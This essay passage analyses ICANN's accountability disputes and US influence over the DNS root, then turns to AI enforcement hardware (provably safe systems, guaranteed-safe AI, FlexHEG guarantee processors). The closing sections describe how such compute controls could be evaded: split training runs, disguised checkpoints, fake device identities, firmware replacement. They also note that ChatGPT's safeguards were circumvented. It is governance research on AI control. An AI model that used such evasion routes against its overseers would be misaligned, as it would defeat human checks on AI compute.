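The panel ruled in May 2021, after two and a half years, though the bylaws aim for six months. According to ICANN's board resolution *Consideration of Final Declaration in the Afilias Domains No. 3 Limited* (2022), the panel found that the staff had broken ICANN's articles and bylaws by moving ahead without a decision, and that the board had broken them by neither stopping the staff nor deciding the question itself. The panel also found that ICANN had failed to tell Afilias in 2016 that the board would not consider its complaints while other proceedings were pending.

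But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dotco or to make ICANN sign with Afilias. It held that ICANN should be the first to judge the arrangement, and recommended that ICANN keep .web on hold until the board had done so. Verisign, which had an obvious interest in doing so, presented the ruling as a defeat for Afilias, and it was right on the question of who would get the domain.

The panel ordered ICANN to reimburse Afilias about $929,000 in legal fees and costs. Afilias then asked the panel to interpret and correct its decision. The panel called this request "frivolous" and awarded ICANN about $237,000 for the work of answering it.

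The board took almost two years after the ruling to decide the question. ICANN's written defence in a later case (ICANN 2023) describes how a committee collected arguments and expert reports from both sides in the summer of 2022 and met four more times to discuss them. On 30 April 2023 the board decided that Nu Dotco had broken no rule. The rules forbade applicants to transfer their rights in an application, and the board reasoned that Nu Dotco had promised only a later transfer of the contract. It admitted that the arrangement fell into a "gray area" and that both sides had plausible arguments. It also told the staff to consider clearer disclosure rules for the next round of applications.

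Afilias's applicant company, renamed Altanovo, began a second IRP in July 2023. ICANN invoked the rule that protects the board's reasonable business judgement in disputes about directors' duties. It argued that directors exercise those duties whenever they act as a board, so the rule covers every claim about the board's conduct. Panels that accepted this argument could examine the staff's actions afresh but would have to defer to the board on almost everything.

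Altanovo withdrew the case in July 2026, according to CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*. On 22 July, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone with Verisign as its operator and that the terms that ended the disputes were confidential. Murphy (2026), in *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, thinks Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, but this is a trade journalist's inference from the announcement's wording. Trademark holders can register the first .web names from 10 December, according to Telecompaper's *Verisign to open initial batch of .web registrations on 10 December*.

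The company that financed the winning bid in 2016 got the domain ten years later. The IRP forced ICANN to answer a question it had avoided and to publish its reasons, but it did not change the outcome. The second case ended in a private settlement, so nobody will find out whether the board's reasons would have survived an independent review. The delay also kept a possible rival to .com off the market for a decade.

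### Winning a case without a remedy

Other claimants have had the same experience. DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa, won its IRP in 2015, when the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's bylaws, but it did not obtain the domain. It then sued ICANN, but the court held it to its lawyers' position during the IRP that it had no other forum, according to CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*.

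Sophia Bekele, who wrote both CircleID articles, founded DotConnectAfrica and led its case, so she is describing her own defeat. The case also predates the transition. At that time the IRP covered the conduct of the board but not of the staff, and the present bylaws cover both.

Bekele lists further cases. The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its IRP and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still refused the applications. A case over .persiangulf ended in January 2026, after 11 years, because the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018 and nobody had noticed. Amazon did eventually get .amazon, though Bekele says that dispute was resolved only after political intervention. Her selection favours her argument, and ICANN is hardly to blame for a claimant's failure to disclose its own dissolution. The cases still support her main point that a favourable ruling does not always lead to a useful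 result.

Under the current system, Namecheap, a company that sells domain names to the public, filed an IRP in February 2020 against the removal of price caps on .org and .info. It won in 2023. The trade news site Domain Incite reports that the panel found ICANN had broken its bylaws and had been too secretive when it renewed the contracts. But the panel said it could not annul the contracts or order ICANN to restore the caps, according to BTW Media. ICANN's board reviewed the matter again and in November 2024 kept the contracts as they were. A California court confirmed the panel's award but refused to turn its recommendations into orders.

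Namecheap had by then started a second IRP. That case ended without a ruling through a letter from Namecheap's lawyer dated 26 November 2025 (Petillion, 2025), and each side paid its own costs. Almost six years of litigation had established that ICANN acted improperly, but it had not changed the contracts, and the caps had not returned by the end of July 2026.

However, Domain Incite notes that PIR had not raised .org prices since the caps were removed, despite fears that it would. This may be due more to the blocked sale than to the IRP, since PIR is still a non-profit and has no purchase loan to repay.

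These cases also show that not everyone can afford an independent review. Bekele puts the legal cost at millions of dollars, and the .web panel made Afilias pay most of its own legal fees even though it won. A company fighting for a valuable domain may accept that expense, but the owner of one .com name will not accept it to contest an increase of a few dollars. ICANN has also been slow to set up the standing panel of experts that its bylaws require. Six years after the transition, Drazek and colleagues still listed it among ICANN's unfulfilled obligations.

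### A reversal over .name

A dispute in 2026 ended faster and better for the people who complained. The .name domain was created for personal names in the form firstname.surname.name, with a matching email address. Verisign, which runs it, asked ICANN in April for permission to end both services because few people used them. ICANN approved in May and confirmed on 28 July that Verisign could also cancel the roughly 22,000 existing registrations.

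Patrik Fältström, who had chaired ICANN's security committee and had held such a name since 2001, filed a request for reconsideration on 5 September. He accepted that Verisign might stop selling new names but objected to the cancellation of names already in use. He also pointed out that once the old names were gone, a stranger could register surname.name, recreate the full address and receive the previous owner's mail, including password-reset messages. Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört* ("What a registration is worth when the registry stops") notes that ICANN had checked the plan for effects on security, stability and competition and had found no significant problem. ICANN had not considered whether a registry should be able to cancel a whole class of existing names.

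Others filed similar requests, and in October ICANN combined six of them. On 5 November Verisign withdrew its plan. It promised to keep existing names and email forwarding as long as at least one registrar offered them, but it still wants to stop new registrations. Four days later ICANN declared its approvals void, according to Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen*.

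Verisign chose to drop its plan to cancel the names about two months after the first request, before ICANN had ruled on any of the requests, so the owners kept their names without paying for an arbitration. Public embarrassment may have influenced Verisign as much as the formal procedure did. Still, the requests challenged the approval before Verisign had cancelled anything, and 22,000 little-used names were probably not worth a long fight to a company whose main business is .com. Reconsideration may work best when, as here, the objector has found a real oversight and the other side has little to lose by giving way.

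### Why the Empowered Community has done so little

Rosenzweig thinks the design of the Empowered Community prevents it from acting. It can act only if groups as different as governments, businesses, engineers and ordinary users agree, which he considers about as likely as consensus at the United Nations. Almost any decision by ICANN also creates winners and losers, and those who benefit can protect the decision by preventing agreement. The community's volunteers also depend on ICANN's staff for administration and much of their technical advice, although the staff's work is part of what they are supposed to scrutinise.

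Rosenzweig overstates the need for agreement when he writes that all the groups must approve. Drazek and colleagues reply that three of the five participants, or 60%, can challenge a board decision. Three are enough for an Independent Review Process (IRP), but rejecting a budget takes four.

There is less evidence of deliberate obstruction. ALAC's two petitions lapsed because neither had a second supporter, so nobody had to block them. Disagreement and lack of time seem to explain these failures at least as well as a desire to protect profits.

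The point about staff is harder to dismiss, because ICANN's own employees summarise public comments for the people who will decide. In the .web case, the complaint was partly about the employees' conduct. Rosenzweig suggests that the community needs outside expertise of its own but does not say who would pay for it.

Drazek and colleagues defend the community's inactivity as a sign of success. They describe the community as a backstop for extreme cases, and say the board has generally avoided decisions that might provoke it. Rosenzweig grants that this could be part of the explanation, since a legislature that never impeaches a president may be satisfied with him. But he thinks the effort of organising a challenge explains more of the inactivity.

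Deterrence is difficult to prove because a decision the board never took leaves no trace. Minutes or testimony showing that directors changed a plan because they feared the community would help, but the retrospective cites none. It claims that if no group asked for action, it was because none believed ICANN had broken its mission or bylaws. But a group may also stay silent because it lacks time or expects to lose. And the .web panel had already found that ICANN had broken its bylaws before the retrospective was published. The community had little reason to start a second case over .web while Afilias was pursuing its own, but its silence is not evidence that nothing was wrong.

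The retrospective proposes judging the reforms by whether they helped ICANN through difficult situations without the breakdowns that the drafters had tested for. It argues that a controversy or a disappointed party should not count as a failure. The standard is reasonable, but the retrospective applies it to an incomplete set of cases. It examines .org, the postponed key change of 2018 and the European Union's data protection law, but leaves out the .web dispute, in which Drazek's employer was on the winning side.

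The data protection case gives their argument only modest support. ICANN's contracts had required companies to publish the postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of domain owners, which conflicted with the new European law of 2018. The board adopted temporary rules, and the community then worked on permanent ones. The authors concede that ICANN could have responded sooner, and parts of the new policy had still not been implemented in 2022. ICANN and the companies did avoid large fines, but the threat of fines came from European regulators, much as the decisive pressure over .org came from California.

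### Has the industry captured ICANN?

Before the transition, Rosenzweig feared that ICANN would end up serving the registries, which pay it large fees. In 2021 he thought his worries about corporate influence had proved well founded, but not his fear that foreign governments would gain too much influence. He also wrote that the multistakeholder model had become "a captive of ICANN". This is a separate charge from corporate influence, because if ICANN controls the community, its staff and board will get their way whether or not the registries benefit, whereas if an industry controls ICANN, the board will favour the registries even against ICANN's own interests.

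Registries have done well. Verisign got its price increase and .web, and ICANN removed PIR's price cap. But the opponents in these disputes were often in the same business. Afilias ran top-level domains itself, and Namecheap sells domain names, so a decision against either of them does not show that the industry as a whole controls ICANN. The .com increase is the best evidence for capture, because it benefited a single registry, nearly everyone who commented opposed it, and ICANN published no economic case for it. Even so, ICANN could say that it was leaving prices to the US government, and the .web panel accepted that ICANN has neither the power nor the expertise to regulate competition. When an organisation declines to regulate a dominant company, the results will suit that company even if it has no influence over the organisation.

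Bekele argues that the record of IRP cases proves capture. She alleges misconduct by ICANN's staff over .africa and says the evidence never reached a trial, so no court has tested it. Panels have found that ICANN broke its bylaws and acted secretly, but these findings don't establish who was in control. Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, replied under her article that her examples were no doubt true but that ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning. His point about inclusion is fair. Non-commercial groups did take part in the disputes over .org, but they lost the one over its price cap, in which no outside authority helped them.

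### Keeping the root running

The technical record is much better. Rosenzweig, who is otherwise critical, wrote in 2021 that the DNS had kept working without disruption, which he considered an important success. Before NTIA withdrew, ICANN and Verisign ran the new root zone management system alongside the old one for 90 days to check that they produced identical files. The root later handled the extra demand of the pandemic and two changes of the root key.

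After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains and shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN declined on 2 March, saying that it had no authority to impose sanctions and that its role in coordinating the internet should not become a way "to stop it from working". The retrospective approves of this answer. The refusal is good evidence of restraint because the request came from a government with wide international sympathy.

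None of this shows that the accountability mechanisms work. No one has had to use the Empowered Community or an IRP to make ICANN repair a technical fault in the root, and the same two organisations were already running it reliably before 2016. The record does show that the two organisations could carry on without a government authorising each change, which opponents of the transition had doubted.

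The two records probably differ because registries, governments, engineers and users all lose if the root fails, but have conflicting interests in other disputes. A serious fault in the root would unite the five groups that the Empowered Community needs, and they would notice it within hours. A price increase or a disputed auction divides them, since millions of domain owners each lose a little while the gain goes to a company that has lawyers and takes part in the process. Objectors in those disputes have mostly had to rely on an outside official or on a panel that can rule against ICANN but cannot correct the outcome.

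## How much influence does the United States still have?

The US government no longer authorises each change to the root, but ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all American organisations that must obey American law. California's attorney general could intervene in the sale of .org because ICANN remained a Californian corporation after the 2016 handover. The federal government also kept an agreement with Verisign over .com and still runs three of the 13 root server identities.

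### ICANN's home in California

No treaty gives any state a right to take part in running the root. ICANN rests on US non-profit law and private contracts, as law professor Joanna Kulesza stresses in CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*. Fadi Chehadé, then ICANN's president, told the Senate in *Written Questions for the Record to Mr. Fadi Chehadé* that the 2009 Affirmation of Commitments included a commitment to keep the headquarters in the United States. ICANN and NTIA ended that agreement in January 2017, but ICANN's bylaws now require its principal office to be in Los Angeles County. Its articles of incorporation place it under California's law on public benefit corporations, and ICANN can change the articles only with the Empowered Community's consent.

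California's attorney general may investigate whether such a corporation is keeping to its charitable purposes, and may sue it if it isn't. He answers to the state's voters, who are a tiny share of the world's internet users, and not to the president, so he could use this power against the federal government's wishes.

Private parties can also go to court. Karl Auerbach, the former director, had a statutory right to inspect ICANN's financial ledgers while he sat on the board, but he had to sue to exercise it. He wrote in a comment under Kulesza's article that the case took 18 months and that he won.

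Federal prosecutors can seize individual domain names through the companies that run the top-level domains. In June 2021 the Justice Department used a court order to seize presstv.com, the address of an Iranian state broadcaster. Verisign runs .com from Virginia, so being in Iran did not protect the broadcaster. The seizure changed Verisign's list of .com names but did not change the root. The site soon reappeared at presstv.ir. An institute in Tehran manages .ir, so the US government could have removed the second address without Iranian cooperation only by interfering with the .ir entry in the root.

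### Sanctions

The US Treasury forbids Americans, including American corporations, from doing business with certain countries, companies and people unless it grants a licence. A general licence permits a class of transactions for anyone who meets its terms. A specific licence permits one applicant to carry out particular transactions.

US sanctions affect ICANN whenever it deals with someone in a sanctioned country. For example, an Iranian company needs a contract with ICANN to become an accredited registrar, and ICANN may need a Treasury licence to sign it. In its guidebook for the 2012 round of new top-level domains, ICANN told applicants that it had sought and received such licences, but that the Treasury could refuse one in any given case.

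A refusal by the Treasury could shut out a foreign company even if it met all of ICANN's own requirements. The Treasury would not have to give any instruction about the root, and the community would have no vote. This is the remaining federal power that can most easily affect who gets to use ICANN's services.

### The .com agreement

The cooperative agreement that once required Verisign to get NTIA's approval for changes to the root zone still exists, but it no longer covers the root zone. NTIA (2024) told Verisign's chief executive that the Commerce Department continued to oversee "a set of limited functions associated with .com".

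The main influence the United States still has is a limit on .com prices. In 2018 the first Trump administration agreed to Amendment 35, which repealed the Obama-era price freeze and allowed Verisign to seek increases. In return, according to NTIA's statement on the amendment, Verisign promised to run .com in a content-neutral manner. Senator Warren's office pointed out in a letter to NTIA and the Justice Department that ICANN must also allow any increase through its own contract with Verisign. ICANN did so in 2020. *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Verisign announced in April 2026 that its yearly wholesale price would rise from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November, the full 7% permitted.

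In 2024, campaign groups accused NTIA, ICANN and Verisign of acting as a "cartel" and called for an open tender for .com. The US government cannot bring one about simply by ending its agreement with Verisign. According to Domain Incite, Verisign maintains that its contract with ICANN would remain in force. NTIA let the agreement renew automatically on 30 November 2024, arguing that it had no authority to set .com prices itself and that Verisign might be able to charge more without the agreement. If Verisign and NTIA are both right, the US government can hold .com prices down a little by staying in the agreement but cannot use a threat to leave as leverage over Verisign.

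### Servers and keys on American soil

Nine of the 12 root server operators are American organisations, including three federal agencies. Under the operators' draft principles, no operator has the authority to publish an altered root zone. Michael Palage, the lawyer who criticised the plan for a root server council, wrote on CircleID that he did not know whether the Trump administration would accept that principle during a military operation abroad.

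The three agencies could do little with their servers alone. If they removed a country's domain from the copies they serve, resolvers that check signatures would reject the altered answers and try another root server. Resolvers that don't check signatures might accept the altered answers, but only when they queried one of the agencies' servers.

The location of the keys matters far more. PTI's two vaults are in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and Verisign's headquarters are also in Virginia. Verisign's zone-signing key is enough to make resolvers accept a false entry, so an official with a valid court order would need to serve it only on Verisign. Dividing powers between ICANN, PTI and Verisign guards against a dishonest employee or a careless organisation, but offers much less protection against a government that can give lawful orders to all three.

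### Should ICANN leave?

The transition's drafters postponed this question because it was not essential to the handover and they could not agree on it. A working group took it up afterwards. Rosenzweig, a member of the group, recalls that much of its work concerned practical problems, such as how ICANN could deal with registrars in Iran.

The group finished its work in June 2018 with a report limited to such problems. It recommended that ICANN apply for the licences it needs to serve people in sanctioned countries, look into general licences, and give registries more choice over which country's law governs their contracts. ICANN can adopt these measures on its own, but the Treasury still decides whether to grant a licence.

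According to Rosenzweig, a group led by Brazil and made up mostly of foreign governments thought ICANN should be completely immune from US law, either through a formal agreement or by moving its legal seat abroad. When the working group did not adopt this, Brazil and several other governments filed a minority report objecting to ICANN's continued residence in the United States. They argue that the arrangement is unequal because a Brazilian domain manager in a dispute with ICANN may have to argue it in an American court under laws that Brazil had no part in making, whereas the United States never has to submit to Brazilian law.

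ICANN could have received immunity from lawsuits without leaving the United States. The United States grants immunity by statute to many international organisations, and Congress has extended it to the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private body under Swiss law. Congress would have had to do something similar for ICANN. But full immunity would have left nobody able to hold ICANN to its promises. The Empowered Community's right to remove directors depends on California's corporate law, and the winner of an Independent Review Process needs a court if ICANN ignores the ruling. Lawmakers could write exceptions for such cases into a grant of immunity, but exceptions limited to arbitration and community claims would not cover an intervention like the attorney general's over .org.

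Moving ICANN would not free it from national law either. Swiss or Brazilian courts would have the last word, and the community would have to check whether its powers were valid there. Those powers may not be entirely secure even in California. Auerbach, a California lawyer, doubts that an outside body can overrule directors as far as the bylaws suggest. John Curran of the North American address registry replied that lawyers had reviewed the design several times during the transition and that ICANN's directors treat the powers as enforceable. No court has ruled on the question, but Curran's argument is stronger for now, partly because Auerbach's complaint about a "membership" of one misdescribes the Empowered Community, which is a designator and not a member.

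Kulesza suggests that ICANN stay a private multistakeholder body but accept duties like those of a public authority, including following fair procedures and submitting to a tribunal that could order binding remedies. That would help claimants who win against ICANN but get nothing, although they would still need some country's courts to enforce an order that ICANN refused to obey.

The case for keeping ICANN in the United States is stronger, because nobody has proposed another jurisdiction where the community could enforce its rights equally well. But staying requires other countries to trust American judges with disputes about their own domains, and a group of creditors has already tested that trust.

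### The attempt to seize .ir

Victims of terrorist attacks and their relatives had won hundreds of millions of dollars in American court judgments against Iran for supporting the attackers, but Iran didn't pay. In June 2014 the creditors served legal papers on ICANN to try to seize Iran's domain, .ir. They also tried to seize the domains of Syria and North Korea. If they had succeeded with .ir, ICANN would have had to hand it to a manager they chose, and they could have collected the income from its names.

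In November 2014, a federal judge in Washington ruled that a country-code domain is not property that creditors can seize under local law, because it cannot be separated from the services that make it work. The creditors appealed in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*.

The appeals court also refused, on 2 August 2016, but for a different reason. It assumed, without deciding, that .ir was property and that Iran had an interest in it. The law that lets victims of terrorism seize a state's property also allows a court to protect people who had no part in the wrong. The judges found that giving .ir to the creditors would harm such people. Individuals and businesses with .ir names depended on the domain, and a forced transfer could lead other countries to abandon ICANN and set up a rival root. The US government had supported ICANN in the appeal and given a similar warning.

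The result was good for neutrality, since an American court declined to help American victims at the expense of an adversary's domain. But Iran's domain survived at the court's discretion, after two years of litigation. The ruling left open whether a country's domain is property, and it does not bind appeals courts elsewhere in the United States. Under the same reasoning, a domain with few users would have less protection. Brazil could fairly cite the case as proof that American judges may decide what happens to a foreign country's domain, though defenders of the status quo could reply that it shows the judges decide sensibly.

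### Ukraine's request

ICANN has also faced pressure from Ukraine, which asked it in February 2022 to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN's president, Göran Marby, refused for several reasons. The internationally agreed policies for country-code domains do not allow ICANN to disconnect one on its own initiative. ICANN also could not shut down other organisations' root servers in Russia, because it does not control them. Marby further argued that people need internet access in wartime to find reliable information and a range of views, and that a unilateral disconnection would permanently damage trust in the system.

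The likely effects support him. People outside Russia would have lost access to .ru websites, including those of Russians who opposed the war, within about two days. Operators inside Russia could have kept the names working there, since a 2019 law had provided for a national domain name system. The cutoff would therefore have done less harm to the government Ukraine was trying to punish.

ICANN could refuse more easily because Ukraine had no power to compel it and the US government did not back the request. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued a general licence that allowed internet services for Russia to continue, including domain name registration. The federal government's actions were compatible with what ICANN wanted to do about both .ir and .ru, so ICANN has not yet had to choose between staying neutral and obeying a direct US order.

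### Washington's position in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration openly supported the existing system. In *Rwanda Recap*, Davidson (2024), then head of NTIA, wrote about the importance of multistakeholder governance after leading the American delegation to an ICANN meeting in Kigali.

His successor under President Trump describes the internet differently. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth at The Media Institute Communications Forum*, Roth (2026) praised a "private sector-led model" that resists control by any single government or treaty regime. She opposed efforts to turn the ITU into an internet regulator, as administrations of both parties have. She did not mention ICANN. Taken literally, the model she praised would rule out American control of the root as much as United Nations control. But she also included the domain name system among the parts of the internet that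 shape the limits of speech, and called for American leadership across all of them.

American diplomats said in December 2025 that the United States could not support the draft under discussion at the United Nations' 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, according to CircleID. The General Assembly adopted a final text without a vote on 17 December, according to Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain. The review covered far more than domain names, so the objection is weak evidence about ICANN.

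Palage sees a warning in a 2016 statement by Stephen Miller, now a senior White House adviser. Miller strongly opposed the handover, saying that American oversight had kept the internet free and that Congress had to act before it was lost for good. But the statement is ten years old, and neither Roth's speech nor the position at the United Nations includes a demand to reverse the handover.

### How Washington could take control back

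The old contract has expired, and NTIA cannot revive it alone. NTIA could offer ICANN a new one, but ICANN would have to sign. Palage fears that the president might instead try to reclaim the IANA functions by executive order. The president can direct federal agencies with such an order, but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to command a private corporation.

Some statutes might still give the United States some influence. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could use that power to stop ICANN from serving a particular country's registry, but it would not restore NTIA's supervision of every change to the root zone. The Communications Act also lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. Congress wrote that power with telephone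 and telegraph networks in mind, and no court has decided whether it extends to the root zone.

Congress has the clearest route to influence because it could pass a law requiring federal approval for changes that ICANN or Verisign makes to the root. Both would have to comply unless a court found the law unconstitutional. Opponents of the transition failed to pass a much weaker bill in 2016, when they only needed to keep an existing contract in place.

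The government could also pressure ICANN informally, as NTIA did over .xxx in 2005. It can no longer threaten to withhold its authorisation or to give the IANA contract to someone else. But ICANN's managers know that the Treasury can refuse them a licence and that Congress can legislate, so an informal request from Washington would still carry more weight than Ukraine's did.

If the US government took over the root, no American law could make resolver operators in other countries keep using it. Auerbach argues that competing roots can work if they agree on the existing domains, and that people have stayed with the current root largely because its operators run it so well. A signed rival would still need resolvers around the world to install its trust anchor, and PTI allowed 21 months for its latest key change, which hardly anyone opposed. Most foreign operators would therefore probably stay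 with the American-controlled root at first, even if their governments wanted them to leave.

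## What would have to be controlled in AI enforcement hardware?

Governments that resent American power over the root know that it consists of a short file, two keys and the organisations that handle them. Nobody can yet make a similar list for AI enforcement hardware, because researchers are still proposing devices that would check different things, and what a device checks determines whose keys it has to trust.

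### Chips that demand a proof

The most ambitious design is in *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. They want computers to run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they obey a stated rule. The developer would submit the program with its proof, and the chip would run it only if a checker in the hardware confirmed that every line of the proof follows from the earlier ones by the rules of logic.

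The scheme relies on proofs being harder to find than to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one may take a powerful AI system. Checking it is easy, and one existing checker is only 300 lines long. The chip's owner therefore has to trust only the rule and the checker, without trusting the AI that wrote the program or even following the proof.

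Tegmark and Omohundro call secure hardware that makes such a check before it allows an action a *provable contract*. They would put these contracts into drones, DNA-synthesis machines and chip factories as well as AI chips. A *meta-contract* would set the rules for changing a contract, such as requiring a particular vote. They also suggest chips that need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to run. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines, and could shut the project down by stopping the supply. Even with the proofs, someone would still have the authority to issue tokens and vote on changes to the contracts.

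They argue that only a proof of safety is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists, there must be some way to make the computer violate the rule, and a very capable AI may find it. This argument is sound for a mathematical model of the computer. But the model can omit something physical, such as a way to open the case, so they go too far in calling a violation "provably physically impossible". They themselves list formal models of hardware and of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

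A more immediate difficulty is that today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They see two ways to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that can carry a proof. The AI system could write the code itself, but they admit that putting all its knowledge into code may require an AI about as capable as people, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. Alternatively, a second AI system could examine the trained network and extract its methods, which researchers in 2023 still did mainly by hand.

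### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out more exactly what such a proof depends on. (Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors.) They divide a safety guarantee into three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
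- The *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification, provided the world model is right.

The verifier could supply an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a complete proof. Or it could estimate that limit and improve the estimate with more computing time.

Suppose the waterworks adopts a rule that pressure in its pipes must never exceed a certain limit. A program that never starts the pump obeys this rule but leaves the town without water. If the town then lays a weaker pipe and nobody adds it to the world model, another program could have a flawless proof and still burst the pipe. The checker worked correctly in both cases, and a better one would not have helped, because the mistakes were in the rule and the world model.

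Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications are hard to write without a substantial gap between what people wrote and what they meant, and that researchers have already seen such gaps in AI systems. They suggest using several specifications at once and world models that err on the side of caution. They also want society to settle the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation.

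The case against relying on tests alone is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. But this doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate specification for a system that general. If someone could, they would have more power than the checker's designer, because the hardware would enforce the specification's errors and biases as faithfully as the rest of it.

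### A guard inside the box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a less demanding proposal, FlexHEG, which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could monitor the data and instructions passing between them. David Dalrymple had the original idea, and ARIA, the British research agency where he worked, commissioned the reports on it. He is also an author of the overview and of the guaranteed-safe framework, so the proposals come from a small, overlapping group and don't count as independent endorsements of each other.

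The owner could use a flexHEG device only for *verification*. The device would produce signed statements about its work, for example that training a certain model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the model. Alternatively, the device could *enforce* a ruleset by blocking work that breaks it. Verification needs only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering and somebody to inspect it, but enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, because an owner could otherwise remove the safeguard and keep using the chip.

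A flexHEG device would mostly check things that can be measured, such as the amount of computing, the machines taking part and the origin of the data. This is more practical than demanding proof that a program is safe, but it leaves gaps. If an AI system searches software for security holes, the device cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and combine them later, which would partly defeat a limit on the size of each model.

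Dalrymple originally hoped for a device that applied its rules without reporting to any authority and that could never accept certain kinds of new rule. Petrie and colleagues conclude that early versions probably cannot achieve this. The people who run the system will therefore matter at least as much as the mechanism.

### One training job

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 flexHEG devices, under a ruleset that allows at most 10²⁶ arithmetic operations per model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, leave many choices open, but a strict version could work like this:

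1. *Start-up.* Each guarantee processor checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and rejects outdated versions. It relies on the key of whoever signs the firmware.
2. *Licence.* The processor checks that it has an unexpired operating licence. The licence can also name the oldest firmware version allowed, which forces the owner to install updates. The processor relies on the licensing authority's key and on its own clock.
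3. *Connection.* The company declares which devices will exchange data. Each processor looks up the others' public keys in a stored table, or asks an outside service that can also refuse the connection. It then sends its partners a temporary key for encrypting their traffic. It relies on whoever vouches for the devices' identities.
4. *Comparison with the rules.* The company describes the computation, either in advance or step by step. The processor compares the description with the ruleset and repeats random parts of the work to check that the chip is really doing it. It relies on the keys of whoever approved the ruleset.
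5. *Counting.* The processors add up the operations that have contributed to the model. They also record what data came from outside, and may require an auditor's signed statement that the data are genuine. They then rely on the auditor's key.
6. *Permission or refusal.* The job continues while the total stays below 10²⁶, and the processors block any operation that would exceed it. At the end they sign a receipt with their own private keys. A regulator who reads the receipt has to trust that those keys have never left genuine, unopened devices.

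Counting operations is difficult because devices that exchange results can count the same work twice. Say device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each device kept a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. FlexHEG devices would keep a separate entry for each contributor, so A would record 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would take about 30 megabytes for a million contributors, which is small compared with the data such machines exchange anyway.

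The auditor in step 5 guards against another trick, in which a company saves a half-trained model and brings it back disguised as training data so that the count restarts from zero. If no auditor is available, the devices could accept only data that demonstrably existed three months earlier. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations this way would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and arrive at 30 months.) The rule would greatly delay a company that cheats, but would not stop it.

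### Six powers

The flexHEG reports discuss the following powers in different places but do not group them this way. Each power either appears in the training job or must exist before the job can start.

| Power | Proper use | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the design and production | Confirm that devices match the published design | Pass a design with a hidden flaw, or let unguarded chips leave the factory |
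| Issuing device identities | Vouch that a public key belongs to a genuine device | Vouch for a fake device that signs false receipts, or leave out a rival's genuine ones |
| Signing firmware | Repair faults and add functions | Install software that ignores the ruleset or leaks the owner's secrets |
| Changing the ruleset | Adapt the limits to new risks | Forbid what a rival is doing, or exempt a friend |
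| Granting operating licences | Allow approved users or jobs | Favour one company and starve another |
| Revoking | Withdraw trust from a stolen key or a user who broke the rules | Shut down an honest user, or go on trusting a key known to be stolen |

Firmware signing is the most dangerous of these powers to leave with a single holder. The firmware reads the ruleset, checks the licence and does the counting, so whoever can replace it can bypass the other controls. A government with an equal vote on every rule could still have no real protection if only its rival could sign the firmware. The flexHEG reports propose letting several parties share control of updates by requiring a threshold number of signatures.

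A bad design is harder to correct, because an update cannot change the circuits in a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers into each device and letting the majority decide. One dishonest manufacturer could not then approve a forbidden job alone, though they note that extra processors give saboteurs more chances to disrupt the chip.

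False identities would damage verification the most. If the issuer vouched for a key held on an ordinary computer, that computer could sign a receipt for any training run, and the receipt would pass every test. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. This would expose a device that appears in only one table, but not one that every monitor had wrongly accepted.

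The issuer of a licence can shut down a chip by declining to renew it, without sending the chip anything. Petrie and colleagues point out that this is the only reliable way to stop a device from a distance, because its owner could block any message telling it to stop. But it is slow. If licences last three months, a company that breaks the rules the day after a renewal can keep working for almost three months. PTI has the same problem with the signatures it gives Verisign for each quarter. Shorter licences would shorten this delay, but they would create more work for honest owners and make a failure at the licensing office more serious.

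Location checks could confer the same power. A device can estimate its position by timing how long a signal takes to travel to a trusted computer, called a landmark, and back. This usually reveals only the country. If the ruleset stops devices that cannot confirm their location, the landmark's operator can disable a chip by not responding. Petrie and colleagues suggest concealing which device is sending the signal and letting devices use the landmarks of several states. Either measure would make it harder to single out one owner.

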